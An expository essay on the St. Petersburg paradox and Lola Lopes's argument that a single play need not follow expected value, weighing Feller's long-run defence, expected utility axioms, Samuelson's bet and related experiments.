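# Lola Lopes's short-run objection to expected value in the St. Petersburg game

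## The St. Petersburg game and the long-run case for expected value

The St. Petersburg game is a coin-tossing gamble that mathematicians and philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century. A familiar rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. By that rule, a single play is worth more than any amount of money, although the player will almost certainly win very little.

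In 1981 the psychologist Lola Lopes used the game to criticize the rule of maximizing expected value. Her paper, "Decision Making in the Short Run", argued that the justification for the rule is what happens on average over many plays, so someone who will play only once has no need to follow it. Whether Lopes was right depends on why anyone should maximize expected value, and one long-standing answer does appeal to many plays.

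### The game and its price

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins $2^n, so the prize is $2 for first heads on toss one, $4 on toss two, $8 on toss three, and so on without limit.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Added to expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
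| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 6 | 1/64 | $64 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | $1,048,576 | $1 |

Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the payoff, so every row adds exactly $1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many rows, so the expected value, $1 + $1 + $1 + …, is infinite.

A single play, however, usually pays little. Half of all plays pay $2, and three quarters pay $4 or less. The chance of winning more than $2^k is 1/2^k, so only 1 play in 64 pays more than $100 (the first payoff above $100 is $128). The coin eventually lands heads with probability 1, so the payoff is always finite in practice.

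The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the first version of the game, which used a die instead of a coin, in a 1713 letter to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult, but he never calculated the sum. Gabriel Cramér of Geneva replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The game is named after the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis in 1738. Nicolaus thought that any halfway sensible man would sell his chance to play for 20 ducats. *On Steinhaus' Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Csörgő and Simons, 1993) points out that this is equivalent to 40 ducats in the modern game, whose payoffs are twice as large.

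Nearly everyone finds this recommendation absurd, though it involves no contradiction. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover have defended the infinite price by comparing the full game with shortened versions. A version that stops after ten tosses, paying nothing if the game is still unfinished, has an expected value of $10, and one that stops after a thousand tosses has an expected value of $1,000. The full game is at least as good as each of these however the coin lands, so it should be worth at least as much. But the argument assumes that the thousand-toss version is worth $1,000 to someone who plays it once, which is the point in dispute.

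A more practical reaction is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar. A bank with about a billion dollars can cover 30 tosses, which lowers the expected value to roughly $30, not far from what people say they would pay. This solves the problem for any real casino but helps the theory less. As Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out in 2012, if a player gives even a tiny probability to the bank keeping its promise, that probability times infinity is still infinite.

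### Utility in place of money

Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both concluded that the mistake was to value prizes by the amount of money, since an extra thousand ducats matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. In Bernoulli's example, a pauper owns a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He does well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man does well to buy it at that price.

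The modern form of this idea is expected utility, which is calculated like expected value but with each payoff replaced by its utility. A utility is a number that represents the chooser's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to find these numbers. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the person finds a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This method assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility, an assumption that theorists usually defend with axioms about preference.

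If utility grows more slowly than money, the St. Petersburg game can have a modest price. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility is the logarithm of wealth. Leave aside what the player already owns, and the expected utility of the game is

½ × log 2 + ¼ × log 4 + ⅛ × log 8 + … = log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

The series in brackets adds up to 2, and 2 × log 2 is log 4, so the game is exactly as good as $4 for certain. Bernoulli did count existing wealth, which raises the price a little. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and a millionaire up to about $21.

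Cramér had reached similar results ten years earlier in two ways. In one, he supposed that money beyond 10 or 20 million coins brings no further benefit. With a ceiling of $20 million, the modern game is worth a little over $25. In the other, he set utility equal to the square root of the payoff, which makes the modern game worth about $5.83.

These answers depend on the particular prizes Nicolaus and Cramér chose. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the answers fail when the prizes are larger. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in which utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize, and the game pays $100 for heads on the first toss, $10,000 on the second, $100 million on the third, squaring the prize each time. The utilities of the prizes are then 2, 4, 8 and so on, so every row of the table again adds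 1 and the expected utility is infinite. Prizes can be chosen to make expected utility infinite for any utility function that rises without limit, however slowly, but not for one with a ceiling, like Cramér's first proposal.

Theorists now usually state the prizes in units of utility, 2^n, rather than in money. The player then values each prize twice as much as the one before, so diminishing returns to money cannot explain a reluctance to give up a great deal for one play. This matters for judging Lopes's objection, because if giving up that much still seems foolish, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the probabilities of the prizes.

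### Feller's argument from repetition

According to the long-run argument, one should maximize expected value because average winnings over many plays almost certainly come close to it. The version usually cited is by the probability theorist William Feller, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it in the entry "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility." It rests on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent plays of a gamble with a finite expected value converges to that value. Under the weak form of the law, for any margin, however small, the probability that the average falls within that margin of the expected value approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. The strong form adds that, with probability 1, the average eventually enters the margin and stays there.

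Suppose a gamble pays $3 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value is $1, a result that no single play can produce. After 100 plays, the average result per play will be within 50 cents of $1 about 99 percent of the time, and after 10,000 plays it will be within 5 cents about as often. Compared with a sure 50 cents per play, the gamble comes out ahead half the time on one play and more than 99 percent of the time over 100 plays. In general, if one gamble has a higher expected value than another, it is almost certain to have paid more in total after enough plays. Someone who faces the same choice repeatedly and wants more money therefore has an excellent reason to follow expected value.

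Feller was concerned with what makes a game fair. In an obscure 1949 note that Csörgő and Simons brought back to attention, the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus summarized the principle that a fair entrance fee balances gains and losses over indefinite repetition. A player's net gain after n games is then small compared with n, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. In ordinary games, a constant fee equal to the expected value achieves this.

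Even over a very long run, a player may not break even at a fair game, because a loss that is "small compared with n" can still be large. In a 1945 abstract, *Note on the law of large numbers and "fair" games*, Feller announced an example of a game with an expected loss of zero in which the player becomes almost certain to be behind as play goes on. The loss shrinks as a share of the fees paid, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly.

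### Objections to the long-run argument

The simplest objection is that many choices are not repeated many times. People choose a career or a spouse once or a few times, and when such a choice recurs, the options and the odds have changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is unclear why facts about repeated gambles should bear on these cases.

A defender of expected value can partly answer this objection, because the law of large numbers also covers a series of different gambles, provided they are independent and none is so variable that it outweighs the others. The average result then approaches the average of the expected values. A lifetime of small bets, purchases and insurance decisions may be close enough to such a series. So the objection has most force against choices too large for the rest of a life to offset, such as spending one's savings on a St. Petersburg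 ticket.

The argument also assumes two kinds of independence. First, the probabilities must be independent from one trial to the next, as they are in roulette. In medicine they often are not. A failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread. Second, the value of a win must not depend on earlier wins. This condition is a problem for anyone who accepts Bernoulli's answer to the game. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, the tenth million adds less than the first, and the utility of the total is not the sum of the separate utilities. The law of large numbers most directly supports maximizing expected money over many bets. It gives much less support to maximizing expected utility, at least where the winnings accumulate in one bank account.

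The idea of a long-run average of utility raises a further difficulty. Utility can accumulate over a series of gambles if it is a real quantity, such as pleasure, but if it only represents a person's preferences, it is hard to say what is accumulating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), long-run arguments fell out of favor somewhat as fewer theorists held that utility is a real quantity.

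The law of large numbers makes a bad long run improbable but does not rule it out. A million tosses could all land tails. To turn the theorem into advice, one needs the further premise that a person should act on what is almost certain. Few people would reject that premise at a roulette table, but it is hard to reconcile with paying a fortune for one St. Petersburg ticket, because the player will almost certainly lose nearly all of the money.

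### A game without a finite average

All of these objections apply to ordinary gambles, but the St. Petersburg game has an additional problem because its expected value is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, note that the most standard versions of the law of large numbers require a finite mean, and they cite this game as perhaps the most famous exception in decision making. They also collect estimates for real losses, including those from cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, for which the best-fitting statistical models have infinite means, even though the money in the world is finite.

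Without a finite mean, the average winnings don't settle at a fixed value. They drift upward as play continues, because a longer series gives the rare enormous payoffs more opportunities to turn up. Feller showed that if S is the total won in n plays, the ratio of S to n × log₂ n converges to 1 in probability, though Csörgő and Simons point out that the strong form of this result fails. The fair fee in Feller's sense is therefore log₂ n dollars per play, which depends on how many plays the player has agreed to. It is $10 per play for 1,024 plays and $20 per play for about a million.

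Steinhaus proposed a different set of fees, which vary from play to play in the pattern 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 and so on. Half the fees are $2, a quarter $4 and an eighth $8, so in the long run the player pays each amount as often as he wins it. Steinhaus said explicitly that this solves the paradox by considering a sequence of games rather than a single game.

Feller's result still gives some support to paying a high price for the game. Whatever fixed fee the bank charges, a player who keeps going long enough will almost certainly come out ahead. But the number of plays needed to break even roughly doubles with every dollar added to the fee. At $20 a play, it is on the order of a million. At $100 a play, it is on the order of 10^30, which would take more than 10^22 years at one game per second.

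The formula isn't useful for a single play. When n = 1, it gives a fair fee of log₂ 1, or zero, even though the game always pays at least $2.

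## Lopes's argument about a single play

In "Decision Making in the Short Run", Lopes argues against using expected value for a single play. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion. The wording here follows later accounts of the paper, including her own, rather than its full text.

1. The only reason to maximize expected value is that average winnings over many plays almost certainly come close to it.
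2. Someone who plays once receives a single payoff, which may be nowhere near the expected value.
3. A reason that concerns averages does not bind a person who will never receive one.
4. A person who plays once has a sensible alternative, which is to consider the chance of coming out ahead.

Conclusion: someone who plays a gamble once need not maximize expected value, and may reasonably go by the chance of coming out ahead instead.

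Without the word "only" in the first premise, Lopes has shown that one defense of the rule fails for single plays, but other defenses might succeed.

Her example concerns expected value, but she was arguing against expected utility too. In *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, Wedell and Bockenholt (1990) describe expected utility theory as resting on a long-run perspective, and they credit Lopes with questioning whether that perspective suits one-time events. The argument works better against expected value, which is usually defended by appealing to many plays. Modern defenders of expected utility start from axioms about preference that do not mention repetition, so they can reject the first premise, and Lopes then needs a separate objection to the axioms.

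Someone can also agree with Lopes that long-run averages are irrelevant without accepting her conclusion. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers (2008) asked about a game that costs $2 and pays $6 if a die lands on six. The average payout is $1, so playing many times is a bad idea, but the reader wanted to know whether that matters to someone who will play once. The philosopher David Papineau replied that what happens in the long run is irrelevant to whether a bet is rational. If so, the reason to follow expected value never depended on repeated play, and it still applies to a single play.

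### Peirce's two packs of cards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised a similar puzzle in 1878, in "The Doctrine of Chances". A man must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery, so he will never draw again. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce understood probability as a frequency over a long series of cases, which makes it hard to say why probability should matter to a man who draws once. Peirce answered that a rational person identifies with the interests of an unlimited community, whose choices do form a long series.

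The puzzle is also a problem for Lopes, who thinks a gambler who plays once should care about the chance of coming out ahead. If probabilities mattered only because of repetition, that chance would be as irrelevant to a single play as expected value is. So she must accept that probabilities can guide a single choice directly.

I think she can accept this at little cost.

Choosing the red pack requires only preferring a larger chance of the better result to a smaller one. Maximizing expected value also requires assuming that doubling a prize exactly makes up for halving its probability, however small the probability gets. Peirce's example doesn't support that assumption, and every row of the St. Petersburg table depends on it.

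### A hundred businesses

Lopes's main illustration is a business that sells plays of the game for $100 each. Judged by expected value, this is a very bad deal for the seller, because the expected payout on each play is infinite. Lopes simulated 100 such businesses, each selling a million plays. Wedell and Bockenholt report that 90 of them were still making considerable profits at the end, although such a business would go bankrupt in a long enough run.

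Feller's theorem explains why most of the sellers did so well. In a million plays, each of the first twenty or so possible prizes turns up about as often as its probability predicts and costs the seller about $1 per play. Larger prizes usually don't turn up, so the seller usually doesn't pay the dollars they add to the expected value. The average payout per play is therefore typically the $20 that Feller's formula gives, and the seller keeps about $80 million of the $100 million in fees.

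These figures assume a smallest prize of $2. Some versions of the game start at $1, which halves the payouts. Wedell and Bockenholt do not report which version Lopes used or whether a business closed when it first fell into debt, but a rough calculation suggests an answer to both questions.

If only the final balance counted, few businesses would fail. With a smallest prize of $2, a business has about $80 million left after the usual payouts, so it normally takes a play of at least 27 tosses, paying $134 million or more, to put it in debt. The chance of such a play in a million plays is about 1.5 percent. Allowing for combinations of smaller prizes, 1 or 2 businesses in 100 would end in debt, and the chance of ten or more failures among 100 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

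The reported result fits much better if each business closed when it first fell into debt. A business with no reserves is in the most danger at the start, when a single prize of $128 is enough to close it. By the hundredth play, it takes a prize of more than $9,000. Over a million plays, these risks add up to roughly 20 failures in 100 if the smallest prize is $2, and roughly 10 if it is $1. So Lopes's businesses probably closed at their first debt, and her smallest prize was probably $1. In that case, about half of the failures would have come in the first thousand plays, because the businesses started without capital.

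A million plays would be more than enough to bring the average of an ordinary coin-flip gamble close to its expected value, so the simulation is good evidence that the long-run argument cannot justify a price of $100 for this game. It is much weaker evidence about single plays of gambles with a finite expected value, and for those Lopes has to rely on her general argument.

Counting profitable businesses also leaves out how much the others might owe. If a customer's first heads comes on toss 40, the seller owes more than a trillion dollars. A defender of expected value can reply that the 90 successful businesses took a terrible risk and were lucky. The disagreement is about how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous loss, which can't be settled by counting the businesses that made money.

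### Coming out ahead and reaching a target

In her 1981 paper, Lopes proposed judging a gamble by "the probability of coming out ahead" instead of by its expected value. Wulff, Hills and Hertwig quote the phrase in *How short- and long-run aspirations impact search and choice* (2015). In their example, a gamble costs $5 and has a 10 percent chance of paying $100. Its expected profit is $5, but a buyer who plays once has a 90 percent chance of losing $5. Over 100 plays, the buyer has about a 94 percent chance of coming out ahead. In the St. Petersburg game, a player who pays $100 has a 1 in 64 chance of coming out ahead, while one who pays $3 has a 1 in 2 chance. Judging the game by this probability leads to the kind of modest price that most people find sensible.

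But this rule is too crude to use on its own. Wulff and colleagues point out that the $5 gamble would lose nine times out of ten even if the prize were $100,000, and it is hard to believe that nobody should take that gamble. The rule can also lead to reckless choices. It favors a gamble with a 99 percent chance of winning a dollar and a 1 percent chance of losing one's house over doing nothing.

Course notes from the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* also compare two coin flips. One wins $1,002 or loses $1,000, and the other wins $1,000,002 or loses $1,000,000. Both have an expected value of $1 and a one-half chance of coming out ahead, so neither measure distinguishes them. Yet few people would treat them alike, because losing a million dollars would ruin most people.

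An aspiration level, a target result that someone wants a good chance of reaching, handles this case better because the target doesn't have to be zero. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bankruptcy can accept the smaller coin flip and refuse the larger one. In a footnote to her later work, Lopes said she had already taken the view in the 1981 paper that people sometimes maximize their chance of reaching such a level.

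Lopes later developed a fuller theory in *Between Hope and Fear* (1986), which combined aspiration levels with a lasting difference between people. Some focus on the worst results and want security, while others focus on the best and want potential. The aspiration level depends more on the situation, including a person's needs and the available options. Subsistence farmers, for example, often plant enough food for the household before they risk any land on cash crops. But if the safe crops cannot feed the household, a risky crop may be the only reasonable choice.

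Lopes studied these motives with lotteries of 100 tickets, each worth about $100 on average. In the "short shot", one ticket paid nothing and 31 paid the top prize of $130. In the "long shot", 31 tickets paid nothing and one paid $439. For someone who wants security and hopes to win at least $50, the short shot serves both aims better. If the prizes become losses, the two aims conflict. The short shot limits the loss to $130, but it gives only a 10 percent chance of losing $50 or less, compared with 53 percent for the long shot.

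Sandra Schneider and Lopes tested this with 30 risk-averse and 30 risk-seeking students. For gains, the risk-averse students' preferences fell steadily from the safest lottery to the riskiest. For losses, they tended to prefer lotteries of intermediate risk, as the theory predicts when security and aspiration conflict.

Lopes also wrote that maximizing the chance of reaching an aspiration level violates the axioms of expected utility theory. This is not quite right for a fixed target. If every result that reaches the target has a utility of 1 and every other result has a utility of 0, a gamble's expected utility is its chance of reaching the target. Lopes knew that a utility function could bend near a target, but she considered this an ad hoc repair.

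A real conflict with expected utility arises when the target depends on the options being compared. Suppose someone always picks whichever option is more likely to pay the larger amount. She prefers a 60 percent chance of $4 to a sure $3. She prefers a gamble with a 40 percent chance of $5 and a 60 percent chance of $2 to the $4 gamble, because it pays more 64 percent of the time. But she also prefers the sure $3 to the $5 gamble, which pays only $2 most of the time. Her preferences go in a circle, so no set of utilities can represent them.

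In *When time is of the essence*, Lopes (1996) still defended rules based on probability for choices that involve a target, and she challenged the usual standards for calling a choice irrational. But she gave averages a larger role than before, proposing that people may use two criteria, one of which is a weighted average. This view is easier to defend than judging a gamble only by the chance of coming out ahead, but it gives less definite advice about a single play.

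### Experiments with single and repeated gambles

People treat one play differently from many. In the best-known example, a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused one favorable bet but offered to take a hundred. Psychologists have since tested whether repetition also reduces choices that conflict with expected utility.

One such conflict is the certainty effect. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, used a choice between a sure $60 and an 80 percent chance of $100. Many people take the sure $60. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25 percent chance of $60 and a 20 percent chance of $100, and now more people choose the $100 gamble. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the sure $60 implies that u($60) > 0.8 × u($100). Choosing the 20 percent chance of $100 implies that 0.25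 × u($60) < 0.2 × u($100), or u($60) < 0.8 × u($100), so no one's utilities can be consistent with both choices.

In 1987, Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar found that a close variant of this effect, with a 99 percent chance in place of certainty, disappeared when people chose for ten plays instead of one. A similar effect involving very small probabilities disappeared at 100 plays. Both effects disappeared mainly because more people chose the option with the higher expected value when the probabilities of winning were large.

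Wedell and Bockenholt studied a different inconsistency, called preference reversal. Many people would rather play a gamble with a 90 percent chance of $10 than one with a 10 percent chance of $100, yet ask a higher price to sell the second gamble. In their first experiment, 55 students chose between and priced imaginary gambles to be played either once or ten times. Of the 54 students who showed any reversals, 63 percent showed fewer with ten plays and 15 percent showed more. An aspiration level could explain part of this. The $100 gamble will probably pay nothing on one play, but over 100 plays it is almost certain to pay something, and it pays more in total than the $10 gamble about 60 percent of the time. However, the students' sensitivity to differences in expected value did not change significantly with the number of plays, so repetition did not simply turn them into expected value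 maximizers.

Wulff and colleagues had 124 students in Basel learn about gambles by sampling results before they chose. In one condition, the payoff was a single random draw multiplied by 100, and in another it was the total of 100 random draws, so the average stakes were the same. The students sampled more when they expected 100 draws, and their choices fitted expected value better. With a single draw, their choices fitted the aim of winning something. Sampling less made some sense in that condition, because in simulations it took about 4 samples per option to identify the one more likely to win 80 percent of the time, but about 34 to identify the one with the higher average as reliably.

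Later evidence gives less support to the idea that repetition removes violations of expected utility. DeKay and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,391 participants, comparing a single play with 10 or 100 plays. Repetition reduced the certainty effect and the small-probability effect on average but did not eliminate them. Encouraging people to think about the long run made no reliable difference, and neither did their skill with numbers. The reduction seems real, but Keren and Wagenaar's results probably overstated it.

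These experiments measure what people choose, but Lopes's conclusion is about what they may reasonably choose. The same behavior also has several explanations. Lopes can argue that people ignore expected value on a single play because they have no reason to follow it, while her critics can argue that ignoring it is a mistake that repetition helps people notice. Tversky and Bar-Hillel's *Risk* (1983), a reply to Lopes, drew attention to the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. Wulff and colleagues note that a package of 100 plays has a different spread of results from one play, so a person with a single utility function can refuse one play and accept 100.

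The popularity of a choice does not make it reasonable. Over 100 plays, the sure $60 pays $6,000, while the 80 percent chance of $100 pays about $8,000 and falls below $6,000 less than once in 100,000 attempts. In the studies by DeKay and colleagues that gave the same people both choices, the usual pattern, which includes taking the sure $60, almost always remained the most common. That preference is hard to defend on either Lopes's view or her critics'.

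## Defences of expected utility that do not rely on repetition

Tversky and Bar-Hillel defended expected utility in *Risk*, their reply to Lopes. This rule can be justified without appealing to long-run averages. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1944 from a few axioms about preferences between single gambles.

### From preferences to expected utility

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out five axioms. They concern a person choosing between gambles with known probabilities.

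- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
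- **Reduction.** If two gambles give the same prizes with the same probabilities, she finds them equally good, even if one reaches those probabilities in several stages.

If her preferences satisfy all five, we can assign utilities to the prizes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

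The holiday example shows why the axioms lead to an expectation. The traveler finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose someone offers her a coin flip between Cardiff and Bangkok. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good without changing how much the gamble is worth to her. Heads now gives her Cardiff and tails gives her a 3/4 chance of it. By reduction, this is a 1/2 + (1/2 × 3/4) = 7/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility of the coin flip is also 7/8 if Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok 3/4 and Amsterdam 0.

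The same replacement turns any gamble over these holidays into some chance of Cardiff, and the gamble with the highest expected utility gives the largest chance. For anyone who accepts the axioms, every choice between one-off gambles therefore reduces to a choice between chances of the same prize, like the one Peirce's man faced with his two packs of cards.

### What independence requires

That argument depends mostly on the independence axiom. Suppose a woman prefers a sure $60 to an 80 percent chance of $100. Before she gets either, she must roll a four-sided die. She gets nothing if she rolls a 1, 2 or 3, and she gets whichever option she named beforehand if she rolls a 4. Independence requires her to name the $60.

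Her answer matters only if the die shows 4, and then she faces the original choice again. If she names the $100 gamble, she will want to change her mind in that case. Yet before the roll she is choosing between a 25 percent chance of $60 and a 20 percent chance of $100, and many people in the certainty-effect experiments switched to the $100 at those odds.

Someone who switches can reply that the original $60 was attractive because it was certain, and that with the die roll it no longer is. A defender of expected utility could treat "nothing, after turning down a sure $60" as a worse result than plain nothing, which would make the switch consistent with the axiom. But if people may redescribe results this freely, independence rules out very little. The defense is strongest if the person cares only about money, and in that case the argument about changing her mind seems persuasive to me even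 for a single roll.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described a bet he had offered colleagues over lunch. Each could name a side of a coin, win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. One refused, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but said he would take 100 such bets. American prices have risen about tenfold since 1960, so the stakes were larger than they look.

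The series is attractive because its expected gain is $5,000 and the colleague comes out ahead if he wins at least 34 of the 100 tosses. Wedell and Bockenholt put his chance of losing money at less than 1 in 2,000, and his chance of losing $1,000 or more at less than 1 in 25,000. On a single toss, his chance of losing is 1 in 2. Lopes's view would lead one to expect people to prefer the series to a single toss, and many people find that preference sensible.

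Samuelson thought taking the series was a mistake. The colleague accepted expected utility theory, under which a high chance of winning is not enough to justify the series, because he could also lose $10,000. Samuelson added that the same appeal to near certainty would justify paying any fixed price for the St. Petersburg game, provided the player could play often enough.

He also proved that an expected utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she might reach during the series must refuse the series.

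The proof works backward from the last toss. Write u(w) for the utility of having wealth w. Refusing the bet at w means that

½ × u(w + 200) + ½ × u(w − 100) < u(w).

If she has agreed to 100 tosses and has finished 99, the inequality implies that the last toss lowers her expected utility, whatever her wealth is by then. A package of 100 tosses is therefore worse for her than a package of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 tosses are worse than 98, and so on down to one toss, which is worse than none. So 100 tosses are worse than none. The argument does not assume that she can quit early, because each step compares two complete packages.

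Samuelson suggested that his colleague really wanted to spread his risk, and should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. The chance of losing money would be just as small as with 100 bets at the original stakes, but the worst possible loss would be $100 and the expected gain $50. Similarly, an insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. Its owners become safer when they divide the risk on the same ships among more people.

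### Refusing at every level of wealth

The theorem depends on the assumption that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives this range as $9,900 below his current wealth to $19,800 above it. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would accept the bet when richer might reasonably accept a long series of bets.

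Whelan (2024) reports in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that Tversky and Bar-Hillel gave an example in which a person whose utility function has a kink at a particular level of wealth refuses one bet but accepts two. A simple function of this kind adds 1 unit for each dollar above the person's current wealth and subtracts 2.5 for each dollar below it. One coin toss to win $200 or lose $100 then has an expected utility of (½ × 200) − (½ × 250) = −25, so she refuses. Two tosses give her a quarter chance of gaining $400, a half chance of gaining $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. Their expected utility is 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so she accepts.

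Her preferences satisfy all the axioms. But she refuses the single bet only while her wealth is within about $33 of the kink, and it would be a strange coincidence if everyone who refused such bets had wealth that close to a kink. A more natural explanation is that the kink moves with the person's wealth, like the shifting reference point Tversky and Bar-Hillel used to explain such reversals. A person whose kink moves after every toss no longer has a single utility function for wealth, so this explains the colleague's choices without showing that he was consistent.

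Economists disagree about how often a consistent person could refuse a single bet but accept a series of them. Ross (1999) argued in *Adding Risks* that accepting a series of good bets is compatible with expected utility and "quite usual," even when each bet is unacceptable alone. As Whelan explains, Ross's result requires a limit on how much losses can reduce utility and no limit on how much gains can increase it. Whelan instead made the standard economic assumption that people become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. He proved that, for small bets, people too poor to accept one must also refuse several. His calculations for larger bets, using a common family of utility functions, gave the same result.

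In one of his examples, a person's utility is minus 1 divided by her wealth. She needs at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times, although eleven losses would take nearly all of that. With $420, she would accept one bet but refuse two, the reverse of what the colleague did.

A result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Thoma cites, gives a more basic reason to doubt that the theorem describes many real people. If the colleague meets Samuelson's assumption, he must also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. The argument takes only a few steps if each extra dollar is worth no more to him than the last.

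1. Let L be the utility he would lose with his last $100. Because he refuses the bet now, the next $200 would add less than L.
2. Because he would still refuse it when $200 richer, the following $200 would add less than half as much as the $200 before. The same holds for every further step of $200.
3. All these gains together therefore add less than 2L, however many steps there are.
4. Losing $200 would cost him at least 2L, so winning $20,000 cannot make up for it.

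This argument, like Samuelson's theorem, assumes that the colleague would refuse the small bet at wealth levels up to $19,800 above his current wealth. Hardly anyone would turn down the $20,000 gamble unless losing $200 would be a disaster. So the colleague probably did not refuse the small bet for the reason the theorem requires.

Thoma considers the preferences of Samuelson's colleague sensible even if the assumption holds. If she is right, expected utility theory is at fault. Its defenders can reply more simply that he should have taken the single bet. For someone with $10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, one toss is as good as about $49 for certain, just short of its expected value of $50. The bet is worth taking because the stakes are small compared with that person's wealth, which would be just as true if nobody ever offered them another bet.

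### Two short-run rules

Samuelson also considered a rule close to Lopes's: between two options, choose the one that is more likely to leave you better off. Lopes suggested in 1996 that people seem to follow this rule for both single and repeated gambles. It fits the colleague's wish for 100 tosses. But he also told Samuelson he would refuse two tosses, which the rule favours because they have a 3/4 chance of making money.

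Worse, the rule can produce circular preferences, like those among the $3, $4 and $5 gambles. In a simpler example, a fair draw picks one of three states, and three options pay as follows.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| B | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| C | $2 | $3 | $1 |

A pays more than B in states 2 and 3, B pays more than C in states 1 and 3, and C pays more than A in states 1 and 2. Someone who follows the rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the preferred option in each pair has a 2/3 chance of paying more. But each option offers an equal chance of $1, $2 or $3, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to prefer any of them.

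Such a person could lose money before the draw takes place. If she holds A, she should be willing to pay a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then holds A again and has lost three cents. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list two further problems with preferences like these. First, the pairwise preferences don't determine a choice when all three options are available. Second, anyone who controls the order of the comparisons can control the result. If she compares A with B first and the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A.

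Lopes could answer that a person who chooses only once between two options will never meet the swaps, and so won't lose the three cents. But that doesn't explain why the person should prefer A to B. Bar-Hillel and Margalit concluded that the case for transitivity is strong but not always decisive. One of their exceptions is a competition, where the value of an option depends on the one it is up against. Choosing A makes sense if the aim is to beat a rival who holds B, but a person playing alone for money has no rival.

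Maximizing the chance of reaching a fixed target avoids the circularity because it is a case of expected utility with only two levels of utility, one for reaching the target and one for missing it. A person who needs $64 tonight, has no use for less and gains nothing from more should prefer a 10 percent chance of $64 to a free play of the St. Petersburg game, which has only a 1 in 32 chance of paying at least that much. Her choice satisfies the axioms of expected utility, even though its expected value is $6.40 and the game's is infinite.

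Lopes's original proposal, to choose by the chance of coming out ahead, can be read in the same way for any single choice, with the target set at anything above the person's present wealth. Few people have such extreme preferences, since someone who did would be as happy with a gain of one dollar as with a gain of a million.

A fixed target does not explain the choices of Samuelson's colleague either. If he aimed to make some money, he should have accepted the single toss, because it gave him a one-half chance of doing so and refusing gave him none. If he aimed to avoid a loss, he should have turned down the series as well, because refusing guaranteed that.

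Wedell and Bockenholt describe a process that fits the colleague better. People first discard any option with too low a chance of reaching their aspiration level, then choose among the rest by some other standard, such as expected value. Suppose the colleague accepted only options with at least a 95 percent chance of avoiding a loss. He would discard the single toss, keep the series, and choose it for its expected gain of $5,000.

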